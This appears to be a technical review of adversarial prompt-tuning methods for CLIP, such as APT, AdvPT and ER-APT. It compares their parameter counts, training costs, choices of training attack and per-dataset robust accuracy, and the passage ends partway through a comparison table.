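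AdvPT's training data also contain less information about the boundaries between classes, because its attack ignores the text vectors and may move an embedding parallel to a boundary or deeper into the correct class. Only attacked images that end up near or beyond a boundary have a large effect on the context. Neither method's objective has a term for clean images, so clean accuracy depends on whether a context learned from attacked images also works for clean ones.

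### Counting the parameters

A context vector has as many numbers as a word embedding, which is 512 in the ViT-B versions of CLIP. The "one prompt word" in Li and colleagues' title, *One Prompt Word is Enough*, refers to a context of one such vector. Even sixteen shared vectors amount to less than 0.01% of the roughly 150 million parameters in CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Context | Formula | EuroSAT (10 classes) | OxfordPets (37) | ImageNet (1,000) |
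|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared vector | 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Sixteen shared vectors (APT) | 16 × 512 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Thirty-two shared vectors (AdvPT) | 32 × 512 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| One vector per class | 512 × classes | 5,120 | 18,944 | 512,000 |
| Sixteen vectors per class (APT) | 16 × 512 × classes | 81,920 | 303,104 | 8,192,000 |

With ViT-L/14, whose word embeddings have 768 numbers, AdvPT's context has 24,576 parameters.

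A class-specific context can therefore have many parameters. With one vector per class, it has as many parameters as a linear classifier on the same 512-number features has weights, and with sixteen vectors per class it has sixteen times as many. Li and colleagues use a similar count to explain why only unified contexts gained robustness from extra length. One vector per class already gives more parameters than sixteen shared vectors when a dataset has more than sixteen classes, as all eleven test datasets except EuroSAT do.

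Zhang and colleagues varied the number of shared vectors in AdvPT from 1 to 50 on the Pets dataset and concluded that the number of parameters did not limit the method. In an earlier version of their paper, they noted a loss of robustness with a single vector but considered it negligible. Their conclusion need not conflict with the gains that Li and colleagues measured for longer unified contexts, because it comes from one dataset with 37 classes and from a different encoder and attack.

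### The cost of a training step

Training compute doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of learned parameters. Computing the gradient for even one context vector requires backpropagating the loss through the whole text encoder. APT also has to run the image encoder forward and backward for each step of the attack. Li and colleagues measure APT's compute by counting forward passes, which compute embeddings, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The same count works for the alternatives.

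| Method | Image encoder, once before training | Image encoder, every training step | Text encoder, every training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | none | 1 forward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| APT, 3 attack steps | none | 4 forward, 3 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| AdvPT, 10 attack steps | 12 forward, 10 backward | none | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Adversarial training of the image encoder, 10 attack steps | none | 11 forward, 11 backward | none, if the texts are fixed |

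AdvPT uses 12 forward passes per image, one for the clean embedding, ten for the attack and one for the embedding that goes into the bank. It also uses 10 backward passes, and these totals stay the same however long it trains. Over 200 epochs, APT sends each image through the encoder 800 times forwards and 600 times backwards, and both totals grow with further training.

The bank doesn't reduce the text encoder's work. Every update changes the context, so the text encoder has to process all the class prompts again, however many images are in the batch. On ImageNet, each step with a batch of 32 involves a thousand prompts, compared with 128 forward and 96 backward passes of single images in APT. The text encoder probably accounts for most of the computation there, so storing the image embeddings would shorten training much less than on a dataset with few classes. Larger batches reduce the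 number of text passes per epoch. AdvPT's batch of 512 on ImageNet needs a sixteenth as many as a batch of 32.

*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), which proposes a competing method called ADAPT, reports training times of 5.83 hours for APT, 9.65 hours for ADAPT, and 11.22 hours for FAP, which learns prompts for both encoders. ADAPT takes longer than APT because it also trains decoy prompts, which it discards afterwards. Training times vary greatly between datasets. On DTD, which has 47 classes, APT with ViT-B/32 took about 12.5 minutes and 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

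Prompt tuning may even be slower than methods that change the model's weights. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which trains small additions to CLIP's weight matrices, states that prompt-based methods typically need much longer training than weight-based ones. It bases this on earlier studies and leaves prompt tuning out of its main comparisons, so we can't conclude from it how APT's training time compares with that of an equally robust, adversarially trained alternative. But it is a reason not to assume that training is fast just because there are few parameters to train.

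After training, the user stores the class vectors, just as with a hand-written template, so the learned context adds no computation per image. *Learning What Not to Learn* measured 1.70 milliseconds per image for APT and 1.97 for FAP, whose image-side prompts remain part of the model.

### AdvPT's hundredfold advantage

Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPT with adversarial training of the image encoder on the Pets dataset. The adversarial training used PGD-10 and the same batch size as AdvPT, and the time counted for AdvPT included building the bank. They concluded that AdvPT was more than 100 times more efficient.

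That figure multiplies two claimed advantages, that AdvPT needs at most a tenth of the time and that it is at least ten times as effective, so it is not a ratio of training times. Both factors come from approximate ranges in the plots.

| Image encoder | AdvPT: time | AdvPT: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: time | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | up to about 1,500 s | 20–50% | up to about 25,000 s | 3–6% |
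| ViT-L/14 | up to about 4,000 s | 60–72% | up to about 80,000 s | 4–12% |

AdvPT's time saving is plausible because adversarial training repeats its attack in every pass over the data, while AdvPT attacks each image once. With 37 classes, the text encoder also needs little computation. The plots are consistent with a speedup of between ten and twenty times.

The factor for effectiveness is much harder to accept because the adversarially trained encoder did so badly. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary CLIP with a hand-written template keeps 24.4% robust accuracy on Pets with ViT-B/16 and 50.3% with ViT-L/14, under PGD-40. AdvPT's results under that attack, 41.9% and 68.7%, fall within the ranges in the plots, so the timing comparison probably used the same test. If it did, hours of adversarial training left CLIP far less robust than no training. TeCoA shows that adversarial training can make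 CLIP's image encoder more robust, so this baseline was probably poorly tuned or unsuited to a small dataset. The ratio is large because it divides by the baseline's 3–6% accuracy, and it would shrink with any competent baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Fast AT, a faster form of adversarial training, and report that it performs much worse than AdvPT. Their plots cover only about 2,000 seconds of training for ViT-B/16 and 5,000 for ViT-L/14, which is close to AdvPT's training times. Most of AdvPT's advantage over Fast AT must therefore be in robust accuracy rather than speed.

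### The two set-ups side by side

The original experiments on APT and AdvPT differ in much more than when the attacks are generated, so their published scores can't show which way of generating them produces the better context.

| | APT | AdvPT |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder weights | robust (TeCoA): ViT-B/32, also ResNet-50 | ordinary CLIP: ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 |
| Attack loss in training | cross-entropy with the current context's text vectors | KL divergence between attacked and clean image embeddings, without text |
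| Attack refresh | new attacks at every training step | one attack per image, before training |
| Attack steps in training | 3 | 10 |
| Training budget | 1/255 or 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Test budget | same as in training | 16/255 |
| Context length | 16 vectors, unified or class-specific | 32 vectors, unified |

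## Which attack should be used during training?

Li and colleagues trained the same kind of context on three attacks, changing only the text that PGD uses to compute the perturbation. Robust accuracy reached 20.2% when they recomputed the attack against the current context at every training step. When they attacked a fixed template instead, it was 12.3%, little more than the 10.3% of hand-written templates with no training. Later methods use a stronger search for perturbations or compute them with richer text, and their papers report smaller gains.

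### Fixed, refreshed and joint attacks

Write $t(v)$ for a prompt made of the context $v$ and a class name, as a sequence of word embeddings, and $t^*$ for the prompt "a photo of a [CLASS]". The three attacks solve different problems:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed:}\quad &\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,t^*,\,y)\\
\text{refreshed:}\quad &\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,t(v),\,y)\\
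\text{joint:}\quad &\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\delta'} L(x+\delta,\,t(v)+\delta',\,y)
\end{aligned}$$

The fixed attack uses the template "a photo of a" on every dataset, even those of textures and satellite images. The template and the image encoder don't change during training, so it is enough to perturb each image once, and training can reuse the attacked image's embedding. APT uses the refreshed attack by default.

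The joint attack also changes the word embeddings. Each attack step moves them by $\alpha'$ times the gradient of the loss, with no limit on the total change $\delta'$. APT then discards $\delta'$ and updates the context using the unperturbed prompt, so the text perturbation affects training only through the images it helps to produce. With three attack steps, the joint attack needs four forward and four backward passes through the text encoder per training step, instead of one of each.

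The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eleven datasets, with 16 images per class, 16 context vectors and $\varepsilon=4/255$.

| Training attack | Unified: clean | Unified: robust | Class-specific: clean | Class-specific: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (hand-written template) | 33.0 | 10.3 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Fixed | 44.42 | 12.30 | 43.52 | 11.13 |
| Refreshed | 51.06 | 20.19 | 54.21 | 20.68 |
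| Joint, $\alpha'=0.001$ | 51.60 | 20.25 | 54.24 | 20.69 |
| Joint, $\alpha'=0.01$ | 52.01 | 19.99 | 54.25 | 20.66 |
| Joint, $\alpha'=0.1$ | 53.31 | 17.99 | 55.10 | 19.42 |

For the unified context, training with the fixed attack raised clean accuracy by 11.4 points over the template but robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Training with the refreshed attack raised them by 18.1 and 9.9 points. Dividing robust by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under attack, which is 31% for the template, 28% for the fixed attack and 40% for the refreshed one. The fixed attack's small gain in robust accuracy therefore came from classifying more clean images correctly, and a slightly smaller share of those images withstood an attack than with the template.

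Training on clean images would have given higher clean and robust accuracy than training on the fixed attack. Li and colleagues compared APT with CoOp-style training, which uses clean images, on the same encoder with the same budget and number of images. Averaged over the eleven datasets, APT's unified context had 6.9 points more robust accuracy and 3.8 points less clean accuracy than the clean-trained context. This implies that the clean-trained context had about 54.9% clean and 13.3% robust accuracy.

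Li and colleagues warned that a fixed attack might hurt performance. One likely reason is that its perturbations reveal the label. PGD moves the features of every cat image away from the template's text vector for "cat", so the attacked cat features share a shift that clean ones lack. Training can lower the loss by tuning the context to match that shift to "cat", but this doesn't help with clean cat images or ones attacked in another way. If the attack is refreshed, a context that relies on the shift is trained on a different perturbation at the next step.

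The joint attack's results depend on $\alpha'$. At 0.001, the text prompts hardly change, and robust accuracy is within 0.06 points of the refreshed attack's. At 0.1, robust accuracy falls by 2.2 points for the unified context, while clean accuracy rises by about the same amount. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to perturbed prompts that lie too far from the original ones. PGD then computes the image perturbation against boundaries that the model doesn't have, which weakens the training attack and makes the result more like that of clean training. Since even the best setting barely improved robustness, they kept the refreshed attack, which requires less computation.

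### Why a stored attack becomes weaker

A perturbation is adversarial only in relation to a decision boundary. Suppose an attacker can push an image's feature a distance $r$ in any direction. The shortest way across a boundary is perpendicular to it, so a stored attack has moved the feature by $r\,n$, where the unit vector $n$ is perpendicular to the old boundary. If training then turns the boundary by an angle $\varphi$, its new perpendicular is $n'$, and the stored attack moves the feature towards it by only

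$$r\,n\cdot n'=r\cos\varphi$$

If $r=0.10$ and a clean feature lies 0.06 from the new boundary, a new attack pushes it 0.04 past the boundary. If the boundary has turned by 60°, the stored attack moves the feature only 0.05 towards it, which is 0.01 short, so the context still classifies the image correctly and learns little from it. At 90° the stored attack moves the feature parallel to the boundary, and beyond 90° it moves the feature deeper into the correct class. The earlier example with cats and dogs on a circle leaves this out, because features there can move only towards the other class or away from it. With many classes, a new context can also change which wrong class is closest, and a push towards the old one may then achieve nothing.

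Training makes stored adversarial images more likely to miss perturbations that would still fool the model. A prompt context can lower its loss on these images by turning the decision boundary parallel to their perturbations, even if a perturbation in another direction would still cross it. An attack recomputed at the next step searches for that other direction.

Li and colleagues' tests on trained contexts show that attacks computed with a fixed template are weaker than attacks computed with the learned contexts. For class-specific contexts trained on all the data, attacks computed with the learned contexts lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 27.1%. Attacks computed with "a photo of a" lowered it only to 42.1%, about half the drop. For unified contexts, the same template caused about two-thirds of the drop. These contexts had been trained on refreshed attacks. Training on the template attacks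 instead would probably have made those attacks even weaker, since the loss would have rewarded resistance to them in particular.

This is also a problem for AdvPT's bank of stored embeddings. Its perturbations don't depend on any text, so they can't become outdated in the same way. But the learned context can still make the decision boundaries parallel to the stored perturbations, and training doesn't generate other perturbations that would cross those boundaries. The main test in Zhang and colleagues' AdvPT paper wouldn't expose this weakness, because its PGD-40 attack uses the same loss as the attack that built the bank. Li and colleagues' ablation doesn't show how serious the problem is, because their fixed attack uses text, unlike AdvPT's.

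*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* compares APT and AdvPT under the same conditions, apparently with ordinary CLIP weights. With 16 images per class and $\varepsilon=1/255$, APT reached 6.4% robust accuracy and AdvPT 2.0%. However, AdvPT's clean accuracy was only 36.9%, compared with 61.9% for untuned CLIP. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments with ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised clean accuracy on seven of eight datasets. The reimplementation or its settings evidently suited AdvPT badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about stored attacks in general.

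Refreshing the attack may not stop a context from learning the attack's own patterns. *Learning What Not to Learn* tracked the loss while training with a refreshed attack on Caltech101. The robust loss stayed stable for classes in the training set but rose for other classes, where the gap between robust and clean loss also widened. The paper suggests that the context learns to recognise perturbations of the training classes but can't do the same for new classes. The curves fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a context could also overfit its decision boundaries to the training classes without recognising any perturbation.

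### Searching a region around the image

PGD follows one path of gradients from one starting point, and may miss a stronger perturbation nearby. ER-APT, the method that *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning* proposes, combines gradient steps with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates and varies them. For each training image it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws nine random perturbations within the budget.
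2. It moves each one by a PGD step.
3. It ranks all nine by the model's loss and keeps the three with the highest loss.
4. It makes three more by adding random noise of up to a tenth of the budget to those three (mutation).
5. It makes another three by taking weighted averages of randomly chosen pairs (crossover), which brings the total back to nine.
6. It repeats the gradient step and the ranking, then trains the prompts on the three strongest perturbations.

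The attack runs for only two iterations and discards the mutated and averaged perturbations from the second. Mutation and crossover therefore affect training only once, between the two gradient steps.

ER-APT learns image prompts as well as text prompts, each of length two, in the first nine Transformer blocks of each encoder. Its loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy on clean images and the KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions. After each epoch, it compares both losses with their previous values and gives more weight to the one falling more slowly. Its main baseline, FAP, also learns prompts on both sides but uses ordinary PGD and fixed loss weights.

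| Test (ViT-B/32, $\varepsilon=1/255$, 16 images per class) | FAP | ER-APT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes: clean accuracy | 65.32 | 66.60 | +1.28 |
| Training classes in the base-to-new test: robust accuracy | 38.05 | 41.81 | +3.76 |
| New classes in the base-to-new test: clean accuracy | 49.58 | 53.88 | +4.30 |
| New classes in the base-to-new test: robust accuracy | 21.86 | 26.29 | +4.43 |

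The robust accuracy figures come from tests with PGD-100. When trained on all classes of each dataset, ER-APT improved robust accuracy over FAP by an average of 1.61 points and did better on ten of the eleven datasets. Its gains were larger in base-to-new tests, where the prompts are trained on some of a dataset's classes and then tested on the others.

Training took between 1.42 and 1.68 times as long as with FAP. The time rose from 19 to 27 minutes on OxfordPets and from 25 to 42 minutes on Caltech101. Nine candidates need nine times as many gradient computations per attack step, but training time grew by much less because a GPU can process the candidates in parallel and the attack is only part of the training time.

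It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the genetic search. In the paper's ablation, removing the search hurt results more than removing the adaptive loss weights. But the search starts from nine random points, and ordinary PGD with nine starts might do just as well. A larger population didn't consistently help. With 6, 9, 12 and 15 candidates, robust accuracy on OxfordPets was 43.13%, 43.50%, 42.57% and 43.20%. The chosen settings have the same clean accuracy in this comparison as in the main results, so the researchers apparently chose them using the test images. This may make ER-APT's advantage look slightly larger than it is.

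The paper's AutoAttack results are hard to interpret. FAP scores 41.87% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, but only 22.90% in another table under PGD-100, which is normally the weaker attack. The reported average gain of 3.29 points under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that ER-APT resists stronger attacks.

A theorem in the same paper is meant to explain why a varied population helps, but it has two problems, so the case for ER-APT has to rest on its experiments. The theorem states that if the average loss over the population is at most $\gamma$, any perturbation within a distance $\eta$ of a member has a loss of at most $\gamma+\Lambda\eta$, where $\Lambda$ limits how fast the loss can change. This bound doesn't follow, because a member's loss can be higher than the average. Nine perturbations also can't make $\eta$ small when an image has 150,528 pixel values. For any nine, some permitted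 perturbation differs from each of them by at least $\varepsilon$ in some pixel value. The clean image is already within $\varepsilon$ of every permitted perturbation, so the nine give no better distance guarantee than the clean image does.

### Attacks computed with richer text

The wording of the attack prompt matters because attacks made with one text may not work against another, as the six-prompt experiment showed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with detailed class descriptions in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. They used PGD on images from six animal classes in ImageNet to lower each image's cosine similarity to "a photo of a" plus the class name. Then they measured the similarity of the original and attacked images to the correct class in three ways.

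| Similarity measure | Attacked images whose similarity fell |
|---|---|
| The template used for the attack | 100% |
| CuPL: descriptions written by a language model | 64.8% |
| WCA: similar descriptions, compared with crops of the image | 28.6% |

For some images, the attack raised the similarity to the richer descriptions. The paper concludes that images attacked through the plain template may fail to fool CLIP when it uses richer text. However, the experiment measured only similarity to the correct class, and CLIP's answer also depends on similarity to the wrong classes. If an attack raises the similarity to "cat" by 0.01 and to "dog" by 0.03, CLIP may switch from cat to dog. WCA also processes the image as crops, and an attack designed for the whole picture may not work on them. The CuPL result is therefore better evidence about the effect of text than the WCA result.

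Zhang, Huang and colleagues used this result to design SAFT, which trains the image encoder rather than the prompt. For each class, a language model writes several descriptions, and SAFT keeps the five whose text embeddings are closest to that of the class name. The attack lowers the image's average similarity to these five descriptions, and SAFT then trains the encoder to raise it.

The SAFT experiments trained on TinyImageNet and tested on fifteen other datasets at $\varepsilon=1/255$. Under PGD-100, SAFT's average robust accuracy was 35.35%, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR, an earlier encoder-training method whose loss SAFT reuses. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the averages were 30.06% and 28.89%, so most of the 3.85-point gain disappeared. Without the step that selects descriptions, SAFT's robust accuracy under PGD-100 fell to 33.64%.

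SAFT's attack may not suit prompt tuning. Users of a general-purpose encoder will choose their own texts later, so it makes sense to train the encoder against several descriptions. APT trains the text that the deployed model will use, and its refreshed attack already targets that text. Averaging over other descriptions would aim the attack partly at decision boundaries the model doesn't have, and results from the joint attack with a large text step suggest that this can reduce robustness. Richer text could still help APT indirectly if it were used to train a more robust encoder for APT to start from.

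### The number of steps and the training budget

There is much less evidence about how long or how strong the training attack should be. *Learning What Not to Learn* uses APT's three steps of $2\varepsilon/3$ for its own method. ER-APT takes two steps of $\varepsilon$, for the same total of $2\varepsilon$.

Li and colleagues did not vary the number of attack steps in their ablations. More steps should bring the attack closer to the true maximum of the loss. Going from three steps to ten would add work only for the image encoder, which would need 11 forward and 10 backward passes per image instead of 4 and 3. On ImageNet, the text encoder also has to encode a thousand class prompts at every training step, so total training time might rise only moderately.

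The benefit of a stronger training attack may also be moderate. Contexts trained with three-step attacks keep most of their advantage over hand-written templates under AutoAttack, so their robustness isn't limited to weak PGD attacks. ER-APT's larger search added 1.61 points when training covered all classes, but part of that gain came from other changes to the method. A text-only method might still gain more from extra steps.

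APT's results at its two budgets come from different encoders, so they can't show the effect of the training budget. The comparison with clean training is more useful, since training on clean images is equivalent to a budget of zero. On the encoder used for 4/255, raising the training budget from zero to 4/255 increased robust accuracy by 6.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 points. A budget in between might give a better compromise, or a larger one might add robustness, but results at only two budgets can't show which.

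AdvPT's stored perturbations are only half as large as those used to test it. But training at the full test budget could reduce clean accuracy without adding robustness, because no prompt context can separate images that the attack has made indistinguishable to the encoder. The best budget therefore depends on how far an attack can move the encoder's features, and a value that works with TeCoA weights may be too large for ordinary CLIP.

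## How much robustness do a few thousand text parameters buy?

In the main benchmark of Li and colleagues, with all the labelled training images and a perturbation budget of 4/255, a unified context of 8,192 parameters raises average robust accuracy from 10.3% to 24.8%. Class-specific contexts, which have far more parameters, raise it to 27.0% but still misclassify 73% of attacked images on average.

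### The benchmark and its baselines

Li and colleagues trained contexts on each of the eleven datasets with 1, 4 or 16 images per class, or with all the training images (100 per class on ImageNet), and tested them on that dataset's full test set. They used the ViT-B/32 encoder with TeCoA weights and ran PGD-100 attacks against the learned prompt.

APT's baselines were hand-written templates and two other methods that freeze CLIP's encoders. One of these methods, adversarial visual prompting, learns a single border of pixel values and adds it to every image. The other replaces the text encoder with a linear layer and learns the classifier's weights directly from attacked images.

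The table gives clean and then robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the eleven datasets.

| Budget | Images per class | Template | Visual prompt | Linear layer | APT, unified | APT, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 45.2 / 32.1 | 44.6 / 31.6 | 30.6 / 21.7 | 51.3 / 35.1 | 39.9 / 26.2 |
| 1/255 | 4 | 45.2 / 32.1 | 45.0 / 32.4 | 46.9 / 34.4 | 58.2 / 40.8 | 54.3 / 37.8 |
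| 1/255 | 16 | 45.2 / 32.1 | 45.7 / 33.6 | 66.4 / 51.0 | 66.5 / 49.0 | 66.6 / 49.1 |
| 1/255 | All | 45.2 / 32.1 | 50.6 / 39.0 | 71.1 / 56.9 | 70.9 / 54.3 | 73.5 / 57.1 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 16 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
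| 4/255 | All | 33.0 / 10.3 | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

At each budget, the template scores are the same in every row because templates need no training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured similar template scores in a separate run for *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, with 32.84% clean and 10.08% robust accuracy at 4/255. All the trained methods used the same sample of images, so comparisons within a row are fair. The table has no error bars, though, and with one image per class a different sample could change the scores noticeably.

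Li and colleagues claim that one image per class is enough for a considerable improvement. That is reasonable for the unified context at 1/255, where it gains 6.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 points of robust accuracy over the template, but at 4/255 it gains only 0.1 and 1.1 points. Class-specific contexts trained on one image per class do worse than the template, losing 5.3 clean and 5.9 robust points at 1/255, and 4.9 and 2.2 points at 4/255. With four images per class they beat the template, and with sixteen they are about as robust as the unified context.

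Part of the gain in robust accuracy comes from classifying clean images better. At 4/255, the template's robust accuracy is 31% of its clean accuracy. If the unified context trained on all the data had the same ratio, its clean accuracy of 54.9% would give a robust accuracy of 17.1%. So roughly 7 of its 14.5 extra points come from recognising more images, and the rest from withstanding the attack more often. By the same calculation, better recognition accounts for about 18 of the 22 points gained at 1/255. The split is approximate because the newly recognised images may be easier or harder to attack than the others.

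Adversarial training had made the encoder much worse on clean images, which left a lot of room for better recognition. Ordinary CLIP with a template scored about 62% on these datasets in the ER-APT experiments. APT needs labelled images from each dataset to come close to that score again.

### What the linear layer suggests about a ceiling

With all the data, the linear layer and the class-specific contexts are almost equally robust. The linear layer reaches 27.5% at a budget of 4/255 and 56.9% at 1/255, while the class-specific contexts reach 27.0% and 57.1%. The two were also close with a ResNet-50 encoder and 16 images per class, where the linear layer reached 39.1% at 1/255 and the class-specific contexts 39.3%.

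The near-tie suggests that the frozen image features limit both methods. If the text encoder were the main obstacle, removing it should have helped more.

The evidence for a ceiling at about 27% is incomplete. Going from 16 images per class to all the data improved the linear layer by 4.6 points and class-specific contexts by 6.3, so a shortage of training images may also be holding both methods back. Li and colleagues report only test scores, but robust accuracy on the training images would help show whether the limit comes from the features or the amount of data. A low score would point to the features (or to poor optimisation), and a high one to too little data.

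The linear layer also underfitted on ImageNet with 100 images per class, and raising the number of passes over the data from 20 to 50 made no difference. A better-trained layer might therefore have a higher average.

Li and colleagues conclude that with 16 or more images per class, APT matches the linear layer's robustness and has considerably higher clean accuracy. For ViT-B/32, this is true only of class-specific contexts, and mainly at 4/255, where training on all the data gives them 4.5 points more clean accuracy than the linear layer. The unified context's clean accuracy is within 0.4 points of the linear layer's in all four settings with 16 or more images, and its robust accuracy is 2.0 to 2.7 points lower. The conclusion fits the ResNet-50 results better, since the unified context reached 58.4% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy, compared with 50.1% and 39.1% for the linear layer.

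APT has its clearest advantage over the linear layer when there are few training images. With four images per class at 4/255, the unified context has 41.8% clean and 15.2% robust accuracy, compared with 32.4% and 13.9% for the linear layer. With one image per class, the linear layer falls far below the template. The class names probably explain the difference, because they give APT text vectors that already separate the classes to some extent, whereas the linear layer has to learn every class from the images.

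The visual prompt gained at most 2.8 points of robust accuracy at 4/255, much less than APT. The training attack is a more likely reason than the number of parameters, because it ignores the learned border, and APT also did badly when its training attack ignored the learned context. A shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain the gap. Li and colleagues chose a border size of 52 to match the unified context, but a border 52 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image holds 107,328 values, thirteen times as many as the context.

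Adding a visual prompt to a unified context already trained with APT raised robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods complement each other, but half a percentage point is a small gain for a second round of training.

### Context length and the "one word" claim

Most of the unified context's gain comes from its first vector. The table shows average accuracy in percent at 4/255 with 16 images per class.

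| Vectors | Parameters if shared | Unified: clean | Unified: robust | Class-specific: clean | Class-specific: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 43.63 | 16.75 | 53.77 | 20.77 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 48.09 | 18.59 | 54.07 | 20.53 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 50.19 | 19.65 | 54.21 | 20.52 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 51.06 | 20.19 | 54.21 | 20.68 |

A single shared vector adds 6.4 points of robust accuracy to the template's 10.3%, about two-thirds of what sixteen vectors add. Going from eight vectors to sixteen adds only 0.5 points. Longer contexts don't seem to help further. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried lengths of 32 and 64 on five datasets and saw no clear improvement in robustness. For class-specific contexts, one vector per class is enough.

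According to the abstract of Li and colleagues' paper, one learned word (a single context vector, different for each dataset) raises clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points at 4/255. With 16 images per class, the gains in the table are only 10.6 and 6.4 points, so the abstract must refer to another setting. That setting is not given in the paper or in the TreeLLi repository, which repeats the claim.

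The most likely setting is a shared vector trained on all the data, because fewer than 16 images per class would presumably give smaller gains, and one vector per class gives larger ones even with 16 images (20.8 and 10.4 points). If so, that vector reaches about 46% clean and 19% robust accuracy, and the claim that one word is enough holds for the number of parameters but not for the amount of data.

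The abstract also reports gains of 26.4 and 16.7 points in the "most effective setting", which uses sixteen vectors per class and, again, all the data. Even the smallest context in this setting, for EuroSAT, has 81,920 parameters, so these gains came from far more than a few thousand.

### Large differences between datasets

Li and colleagues only plot their results for each dataset, but Zhao and colleagues list the numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255 after training on all the data. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-100 unless AutoAttack is in the heading.

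| Dataset | Template: clean | Template: robust | Unified: robust | Class-specific: clean | Class-specific: robust | Class-specific: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.8 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| Caltech101 | 77.4 | 44.0 | 63.7 | 89.5 | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| OxfordPets | 61.5 | 14.3 | 24.6 | 72.7 | 24.6 | 17.8 |
| StanfordCars | 10.3 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 49.0 | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Flowers102 | 30.4 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 87.8 | 55.3 | 50.1 |
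| Food101 | 21.7 | 3.2 | 13.1 | 42.6 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| FGVCAircraft | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| SUN397 | 32.0 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 51.0 | 13.7 | 9.6 |
| DTD | 27.1 | 11.2 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 27.5 | 24.4 |
| EuroSAT | 20.3 | 9.3 | 24.5 | 69.8 | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| UCF101 | 36.2 | 6.2 | 21.9 | 64.5 | 24.2 | 19.7 |

The unified context's 24.5% on EuroSAT is probably an error. Zhao and colleagues report a higher score, 29.8%, for the same context under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. Li and colleagues' average of 24.8% also implies a EuroSAT score of about 36%, if the other ten figures are right.

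For class-specific contexts, the gain over the template ranges from 1.6 points on ImageNet to 46.6 on Flowers102. The mean gain is 16.7 points and the median is 12.0. Flowers102 and EuroSAT account for 41% of the total gain.

Better clean accuracy doesn't always bring much robustness. On StanfordCars, class-specific contexts raise clean accuracy by 38.7 points but robust accuracy by only 12.0. Car models differ in small details, and an attack within the budget can apparently erase much of that difference from the encoder's features. Caltech101, whose classes are very different everyday objects, has the highest robust accuracy with every kind of prompt.

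On ImageNet, a unified context trained on 16 images per class gained just 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to TeCoA, which had already trained the encoder on the full ImageNet training set with the template's text vectors as targets. They therefore expected the template to be optimal on ImageNet. The small gain shows that it was close to optimal but could still be improved, since TeCoA fits the encoder to a fixed text and does not then optimize the text for the trained encoder.

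Extra parameters did not help on ImageNet. Class-specific contexts with four vectors per class have about two million parameters. After training on 16 images per class, they reached 37.2% clean and 9.5% robust accuracy, compared with 39.9% and 10.3% for the template.

The encoder had no such preparation for the other ten datasets, and with template prompts it recognises only 7% of clean aircraft images and 10% of clean car images. APT's average gain therefore reflects both how well it adapts a robust ImageNet encoder to new kinds of images and how well it resists attacks.

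### Compared with training on clean images

A context trained on clean images, as in CoOp, also adapts the encoder to a new dataset, so comparing APT with such a context shows what the attacked images contribute. For unified contexts with 16 images per class at 4/255, APT's robust accuracy was on average 6.9 points higher and its clean accuracy 3.8 points lower, as mentioned earlier.

The next table breaks this down by dataset. The template and APT columns come from Zhao and colleagues, whose 16-shot averages for APT are within 0.1 points of the original ones. The clean-training column comes from subtracting the gains that Li and colleagues report.

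| Dataset | Robust: template | Robust: trained on clean images | Robust: APT | Clean accuracy lost by APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10.3 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Caltech101 | 44.0 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 1.3 |
| OxfordPets | 14.3 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| StanfordCars | 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Flowers102 | 8.7 | 26.3 | 37.5 | 2.3 |
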